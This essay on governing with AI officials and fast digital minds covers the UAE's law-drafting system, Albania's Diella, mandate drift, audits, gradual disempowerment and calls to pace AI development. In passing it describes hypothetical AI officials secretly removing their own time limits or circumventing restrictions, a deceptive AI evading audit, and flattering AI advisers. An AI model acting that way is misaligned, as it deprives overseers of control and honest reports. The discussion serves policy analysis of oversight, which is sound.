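The United Arab Emirates was one of two governments that announced in 2025 that they would bring AI into official decisions. It is building a system to help write its laws. A January 2026 government white paper describes a "digital twin" of the country's regulations, a live model that would track their effects, simulate changes and propose amendments. WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) reports that humans are to remain the decision-makers at every critical point.

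In November 2026 the system was still in development. Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the cabinet, said the government hoped to offer it to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists the following year, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The system should shorten the legislative cycle by up to 70%, and specialists will review its drafts. If it achieves the full 70%, a law that used to take a year will take about 110 days, which a mind at k = 1,000 would experience as about 300 years.

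In April 2026 the Emirates also set a target of running half of their federal government's sectors, services and operations on AI agents within two years (Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*). Al Hammadi gave the example of an agent issuing trade licences, and said that applicants must be able to find out who is responsible and challenge a mistake. The country is a poor test of an electoral mandate, though, because its partly elected national council only advises on laws.

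Albania's AI "minister" has less power than the title suggests. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an avatar, in September 2025 and gave it the job of keeping public contracts free of corruption. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for Diella (Tirana Times (2025)). He has since said that it processes data quickly and does not govern or take final decisions.

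A week after the announcement, the avatar appeared on screens in parliament and gave a speech in a synthetic voice. Fortune (2025) reported that opposition members banged on their tables until the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. The cabinet's programme then passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber.

Prosecutors later put the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest in a case about rigged tenders, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*. The accusations were still unproven in early 2026. An actress who had agreed to lend her face and voice to an assistant on a government website sued for €1 million because she had not agreed to play a minister. A court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the lawsuit go ahead (Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για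 την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026)). Software that takes no bribes does little good if the people who run it can be bribed, and a fast legislature would have the same weakness.

### A thousand years between reviews

Officials running at k = 1,000 would deliberate for 1,000 subjective years between yearly human reviews of their work. By December, they would be about as far in subjective time from the January debate about their mandate as modern lawyers are from the laws of King Cnut, who ruled England a thousand years ago.

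The mandate's meaning could change without anyone betraying it. Officials would interpret it in one case, rely on that interpretation in the next, and forget the reasons for the original wording. Suppose each 25-year generation of officials preserved 95% of the meaning it inherited. After 40 generations, 13% would be left. The 95% figure is invented, but even a small annual drift does a great deal of damage over a thousand years.

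The volume of law would also be a problem. The table assumes that officials pass one ten-page law per subjective week and debate each for 30 subjective days. The last column shows how long each debate would feel to subjects at k = 1,000.

| Officials' speed | Subjective time between yearly reviews | New law per calendar year | Wait felt by subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 year | 520 pages | 82 years |
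| k = 10 | 10 years | 5,200 pages | 8 years |
| k = 100 | 100 years | 52,000 pages | 10 months |
| k = 1,000 | 1,000 years | 520,000 pages | 30 days |

Someone who read 40 pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year would get through 80,000 pages. That is enough to cover everything that officials at k = 100 wrote, but less than a sixth of the output at k = 1,000. Seven people could split the reading at k = 1,000, but none of them would know all of it.

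Officials therefore may not need to be as fast as the people they govern. At k = 100, the ems would wait ten months for a law, much less than the 39 months Europeans waited for the AI Act. If the human parliament also reviewed the rules every month, the officials would deliberate for about eight subjective years between reviews, or two ordinary terms of office. The humans would have some 4,300 new pages to read each month, which looks manageable for a committee with a staff. Ems in an emergency would still need something faster, perhaps a few officials at k = 1,000 with narrow powers.

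### Laws that expire before the vote

Officials would replace many of their own laws, so parliament would not have to ratify every page. If the average law lasted ten subjective years, only about 520 laws would be in force at any time. A parliament with 1,000 hours a year for ratification could spend almost two hours on each.

But officials at k = 1,000 would have passed 52,000 laws that year, and 99% of them would have expired before the vote could repeal them. For example, a law that let lenders switch off their debtors could take effect on a Tuesday and expire that Friday.

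Britain had a similar problem with its American colonies. A colonial assembly's law usually took effect when the governor signed it, and the king's Privy Council in London could disallow it later. In *The Review of American Colonial Legislation by the King in Council* (1915), Elmer Russell counted 8,563 acts that the mainland colonies submitted, of which the council disallowed 469. Some assemblies avoided review by passing temporary laws that would expire before London could object, so the Crown told governors to refuse most laws meant to last less than two years. A human parliament could require AI or emulated officials to submit even expired laws for review, and could order compensation for people harmed by an improper one.

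Old laws cause the opposite difficulty, because people have come to depend on them. Suppose that in January the officials recognise a new form of property. By December, the ems have relied on it for their homes, firms and pensions for 900 subjective years. Parliament may dislike the law but can hardly repeal it without ruining them, so its vote becomes a formality. Repeal would be less destructive if parliament stated its objection and gave the officials a subjective year, or about nine hours, to write a replacement. Monthly reviews would help more, because fewer people would depend on a law by the time of the vote.

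Like samples of automated rulings, the random audits between votes would catch common faults but could miss rare ones. If one of the 52,000 laws secretly abolished the officials' own time limits, a sample of 300 would have a 0.6% chance of including it.

### Keeping officials to the mandate

A state could keep officials from drifting by replacing them often. Each might serve for one subjective week, much like one of Hanson's spurs, before a fresh copy of the person or program that humans originally approved took over. The new official would remember the mandate as if the humans had explained it yesterday, but would know nothing about the laws it was amending. Reading the 5,200 pages in force would take 130 hours, or more than three working weeks.

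The officials would therefore need notes from their predecessors, and notes can carry drift too. In *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, Gilson (2026) interviews the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, whose team gave some AI agents repetitive, thankless tasks. These agents became more critical of capitalism than agents that got praise and better feedback. When they wrote notes for their successors, the attitudes persisted. Hall's team has not yet shown that this changes how agents do their work, but a state that replaced its officials would still have to check the notes they left. The laws could also drift, since a long series of sensible amendments by fresh officials may produce laws that none of them would have chosen.

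A second fast chamber could refuse to pass laws that broke the mandate. Fisher recommends having several independently built AI systems audit one another, so that all of them would have to fail at once. But two chambers that worked together for centuries might come to have more in common with each other than with the humans they served. The state could reduce this risk by staffing one chamber with experienced officials, who would write the laws, and the other with fresh copies, who would judge whether each law fitted the mandate as they understood it. The fresh copies would not serve long enough to return favours to the experienced officials.

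The checking chamber would also need enough computing power. In a story Fisher uses to test the proposal, a malicious president wants Congress to approve a deceptive AI. A foreign ally launches a cyberattack, Congress diverts computing power to defence, and too little remains for a proper audit. A million citizens discover the deception by pooling their own computing power. A fast legislature that controlled its auditors' budget could prevent a proper audit without a cyberattack, by underfunding them.

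Humans could also ask independent AI systems to summarise the laws. Any interested voter could read a 20-page summary of 5,200 pages, but a summary that left out one important clause could be worse than none. The state might publish the full text and pay anyone who found a serious omission. Fast minds could search the whole code, and a human panel would need to read only the disputed passage. This would work less well if the harm came from many small changes, each of which a summary could reasonably omit.

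The humans need a reason to trust the first summariser. Fisher proposes a "trust relay", in which people vet the first systems while they still build AI themselves, and each trusted system then helps to vet the next. If Fisher is right, governments would have to start vetting before AI development is fully automated.

Finally, the electorate could reserve some matters for itself, most obviously the mandate, the audits, the officials' own speed and number, and anything irreversible, such as erasing a mind. A law on a reserved matter would have no effect until humans approved it, so the one law in 52,000 that abolished the officials' time limits would be void even if no auditor found it. Officials might still get around the restriction. If they could not legislate on the electricity supply, for example, they could subsidise computing until ems had bought most of the power. The mandate would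 need to limit the outcome as well, perhaps by capping how much electricity the ems may use.

Reserved matters have to wait for the humans. A constitutional amendment put to a yearly vote might arrive 1,000 subjective years after the ems asked for it. The American colonists made a similar complaint in the Declaration of Independence, where they wrote that the king made urgent laws wait for his approval and then "utterly neglected to attend to them". Because of this delay, a short list of reserved matters is easier to defend, and the parliament should have a deadline for answering.

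### Unread laws and unreadable ones

A system like this could work well and still not be self-government, because voters who approved 520 laws from a summary would have had little part in making any of them. Schneier on Security asks whether people would accept policies beyond human understanding because they worked, or would reject a government in which humans were "only nominally in charge". *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* raises the concern that the Habermas Machine's opacity could undermine the legitimacy of what it writes. A critic in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation.

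Defenders of a fast legislature can answer that citizens already obey laws they have never read. Few people have read their country's tax code, and legislators often vote on bills they know only from a briefing. People rely on parties, journalists and lawyers to tell them when something is wrong with a law, and AI summaries would do the same job.

This answer is only partly convincing. A citizen who has not read the tax code can hire someone who has, and the code will probably be much the same next month. A law that fast officials replaced every ten subjective years would last less than four calendar days. Kolt's warning about rules that change before humans can learn them applies here, so laws that bind humans would have to change at a human pace, whoever writes them.

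The ems would have no such trouble, because they could read each law, argue about it and live under it for ten years. They also have the most to lose from a slow government, since a debtor whom a lender is about to switch off cannot wait 500 years for parliament to act. If ems are minds with interests, the state owes them a timely government. It would owe nothing to fast AI agents that experienced nothing, and could reasonably tell their human owners to wait.

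But if the ems can follow the laws and have the most at stake in them, it is odd for the mandate to come from the humans. The colonists objected to distant rulers as well as slow ones. It would be fairer to let the ems elect the officials on their own calendar and have the human parliament ratify only the laws that affected humans. Parliament would then have far fewer than 520 laws to read. A joint court could decide which laws affected humans, but humans would have good reason to insist that a disputed law wait until their own judges had read it.

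## Whether slow institutions are bypassed or hold change back

Fast minds would wait for human judges only if humans could make them. Writers disagree about whether accelerating change will leave slow institutions behind or be slowed down by them.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine that the discoveries, inventions and conflicts of 1925 to 2025 had all happened in ten years. Scientists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

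If people had also thought and talked ten times faster, history would have run the same course in less time. The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but human thought and official calendars do not. They compare it to living through the real century with everyone awake for only 100 minutes a day. Humans are awake for about 1,000 minutes a day, so by the same comparison, digital minds running 1,000 times faster than humans (k = 1,000) would have legislators who were awake for one minute of each subjective day.

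MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI can match human researchers. They estimate this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. That is still far more than needed when they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments. But more thinking doesn't speed up work that is limited by something else, such as the time a drug trial takes to run.

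### What advisers cannot do in time

Officials could use AI advisers that think as fast as the technology changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such advisers to help a great deal, but not enough. Someone might use moderately capable AI to seize power before anyone had built an adviser good enough to prevent it. Procurement and secrecy rules already make it hard for many American and British civil servants to use the best models. An adviser might flatter a minister, or the minister might ignore good but unwelcome advice. A human also has to absorb the advice, perhaps for a meeting scheduled months ago.

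They therefore want people to settle some matters before the acceleration starts. Terms of office last for years, so whoever holds power when it starts will probably hold it throughout. Governments need rules on the rights of digital beings and on claims to resources in space, because early claims would be hard to reverse. Developers need to decide what an AI should do if a president gives it an order that may be unconstitutional. Nanotechnology will probably arrive late, so most preparation for it can wait until better AI can help.

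Agreements to share power have to come early because the eventual winner won't want to share. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and the winner takes everything. A treaty could instead guarantee the country a 20% share. If the country values a share s at √s, the treaty is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45 to it and the race only 0.2, so it would sign. But if it then won, it could keep everything, worth 1, instead of honouring the treaty for 0.45, so the treaty would need some means of enforcement. If the country valued each additional share as much as the last, the treaty and the race would both be worth 0.2, and it would have no particular reason to sign.

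MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing on a sign that the acceleration has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. That sign would need a careful definition. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, but writing code is only part of a researcher's work.

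### Losing control without losing office

A parliament can keep all its legal powers and still decide very little, because others act before it meets. Suppose people come to depend on some new arrangement so heavily after s subjective years that nobody can undo it. At speed k this takes s/k calendar years, so an institution with a cycle time of C years can reverse the arrangement only if

C < s/k.

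If s is 25 years of the minds' own time and parliament needs six months to act, it can keep up with minds running at less than 50 times human speed (k = 50). At k = 1,000, it would have only about nine days. Fast minds could also take their bargains and disputes to private forums, as the diamond dealers did, leaving official courts with little to decide.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process that requires neither fast minds nor a plot. They argue that states and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because neither has ever been able to run without human labour. AI could gradually remove that need.

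1. **Firms replace workers.** Competition pushes out firms that keep humans in charge. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, so a great deal depends on it. The figure also held through electrification and computers, which suggests that displaced workers find other work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete at nearly all mental work.
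2. **The state taxes AI profits instead of wages.** It then has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. The evidence comes from "rentier" states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to listen less to their people. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so existing institutions may survive the change.
3. **The state automates its police and army.** At present, soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991 members of a Soviet special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Obedient machines would remove this check, though no state has yet replaced most of its soldiers.
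4. **AI drafts and interprets the law.** The Emirates are already building a system to help with the drafting. Kulveit and colleagues fear that law could become too complex for people to use without AI.
5. **Elections continue but matter less.** Politicians rely on AI to tell them what to pass and what the existing law means. This is a forecast, and no country provides an example.

The steps reinforce one another. For instance, a company that profits from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying against limits on it. The result might look like prosperity, with less crime and better services, while citizens lost the means to object if conditions got worse.

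*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence. This assumption is doubtful because losing influence takes time and people may notice. Millions of unemployed voters could elect a government that closes data centres while elections still matter. The scenarios therefore require voters to lose their power before they are angry enough to use it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen, since AI may also shape what voters read and believe.

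### The case for a brake

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that slow institutions will largely set the pace of change. They distinguish inventing an AI method from turning it into products and from getting people to use those products. Invention can be sudden, but the economy changes only as organisations rearrange their work. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for almost 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines, then hire and train workers differently.

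Organisations also have good reasons to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer models are harder to check before use. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had done well in internal tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

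The same caution limits how fast AI can learn from the world. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars have also improved through repeated practice and correction, but over more than two decades, because their mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to forbid rapid experiments on patients or economies too.

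In one survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey predates today's agents. More recently, Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues (2026) argue in a Lawfare podcast that the structure of the legal profession will stop AI from making legal services much cheaper any time soon.

Companies have adopted AI far faster where they don't need outside approval. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. No regulator or customer had to approve that change, though more code doesn't necessarily mean better products.

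*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives institutions many points at which to intervene. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a clear exception, because the agents were running on experimental models in a test. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another of their replies, treats jobs and misuse separately. They expect gradual effects on work because adoption is slow, but against misuse they recommend resilience, meaning defences spread across society. So they do not claim that slow adoption will stop criminals, who can use AI without waiting for approval.

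### How much of the work needs a human

Institutions can slow fast actors only by controlling something those actors need. Land and electricity are the best candidates. In a June 2026 blog post, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro argued that chips, power grids and bandwidth may now limit AI progress more than intelligence does. If an authority takes two years to approve a grid connection, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed waits 2,000 subjective years for it, though a rival country could approve one sooner.

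Money and courts give humans less control. A state can freeze bank accounts, but minds that pay one another in their own digital currency need a bank only when they buy from humans. Such minds need a state court mainly to enforce claims against outsiders. All these powers depend on force, since an order to disconnect a data centre has no effect unless someone carries it out. If AI ran the police, as in the third step of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, humans might lose the other controls too.

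The strength of the brake also depends on how much of the work involves slow people. Let h be the share of a project's original duration that goes on steps nobody can speed up. If minds at speed k do everything else, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. At k = 1,000 it gives:

| Share of steps nobody can speed up | Speed-up of the whole project |
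|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | about 10 |
| 1% | about 91 |
| 0.1% | about 500 |

A firm of fast minds that made medicines for humans might be only twice as fast as a human firm, because trials and inspections could take up half its timetable. If the same minds wrote software for one another, they might be 500 times as fast. Slow institutions therefore hold fast actors back less when those actors deal mainly with each other. Such work also pays sooner, which gives them a reason to move into it.

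The two pairs of writers disagree partly because they measure different things. Narayanan and Kapoor look at projects that must pass through slow steps one after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse average over all fields, and an average can rise quickly while some fields stand still. If half of all research stayed at today's pace and the rest went 20 times faster, the average would be 10.5 times today's rate, or slightly more than a century of progress in a decade. Hospitals might then look much the same while mathematics and software became unrecognisable. Slow change in some fields would be little reassurance if cyberattacks were among the fast ones.

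### Calls to pace AI development

Marchant's other remedy for the pacing problem was to slow the technology itself, and in 2026 people who build AI began to ask for this. Clark and Favaro suggested a temporary slowdown in June, and an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, pointed out that Anthropic was racing ahead anyway. The AI researcher Gary Marcus dismissed the suggestion as "cost-free" rhetoric before Anthropic's stock market listing.

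Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he hoped to gain "a year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then agreeing on standards among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating worldwide. He wanted companies to start voluntarily because "passing laws can take time", according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Private rules would thus make up for a slow legislature, this time to restrain AI development.

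Voluntary restraint has limits. The Trump administration refused to slow AI development, and a federal law would normally need the president's signature. In early November, an outside group said Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as in the previous year (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using that model to improve later ones (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The postponement will last at least six weeks, and smaller-scale research continues during it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei proposes a wait of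 60 to 90 days in a law binding every company (Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the announcement the same day by proposing evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, though there is no agreed scale for measuring that.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once AI can improve itself, and six waits would add only 84 days. The objection is fair, but a fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. If a new model takes six months to build, 14 days adds about 8%. If AI cut the work to two weeks, the same wait would halve the pace. However fast research became, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four.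 A developer could weaken either limit by continuing its research with the previous model.

Even a 90-day delay is less than half the time the EU needed to pass its Digital Omnibus. Legislatures can move faster in an emergency, as Congress did with the CARES Act, but a routine delay would rarely create that kind of pressure. It would therefore mainly help officials who already had the power to act. Amodei's proposals would give officials some of these powers by making testing mandatory and letting a regulator ban the release of a dangerous model.

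MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such rules would probably need international agreement, since they could otherwise favour countries without them. They also consider having researchers improve algorithms sooner, which would leave less room for improvement when AI took over the research and might make the fastest period less extreme. But this would also bring forward the date by which institutions had to be ready, a serious drawback if they are not preparing yet.

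### Speed limits on minds

If citizens are digital, slowing the technology could mean slowing the citizens. Suppose a state capped every mind at ten times human speed (k = 10). This would ease one of their complaints, the long wait between hearings, because six months would feel like five years instead of 500. If all their friends slowed down too, they would mainly notice that the outside world seemed to move faster.

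A legal cap on minds' speed might not reduce the subjective time they live. If running costs are proportional to speed, savings that pay for 500 subjective years at k = 1,000 also pay for 500 at k = 10, spread over 50 calendar years instead of six months. But a mind that expected to be destroyed in 20 calendar years, whatever its savings, would have 200 subjective years left at k = 10 instead of 20,000 at k = 1,000. It would lose 99% of its remaining life to the cap, unless clock time is the right measure of welfare, as Mogensen thinks it may be. Capped minds would also be vulnerable to uncapped ones abroad, who could plan an attack for 100 subjective years while the capped minds had one to think about it.

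Clans could evade a speed cap, like a cap on votes, by running more copies at a lower speed, so the state would have to limit copying as well. Harsh limits could also be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rights to own property, make contracts and sue would give digital minds peaceful ways to pursue their goals. But minds that lost most of their lives to a speed limit would have less reason to stay peaceful.

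Governments could limit how fast digital minds act without limiting how fast they think, as they already do with human drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the circuit breakers that American regulators introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Under the first version, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. Traders at k = 1,000 would experience that pause as three and a half days in which they could keep thinking, while human supervisors would have five minutes to see what had gone wrong. A state could likewise delay any act that affected humans, such as buying up farmland, and let fast minds deal with each other at their own speed.

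Limiting how often fast minds can act would not be enough where the thinking itself is dangerous. At k = 1,000, minds who could act only once a month would have 83 subjective years to plan each move, and those who designed better AI might never need to act outside their own computers. The state could delay only the dangerous kinds of research, much as Anthropic plans to do with its own models. A 14-day wait would still last 38 subjective years for a digital citizen who worked in such a field, about as long as a human career.
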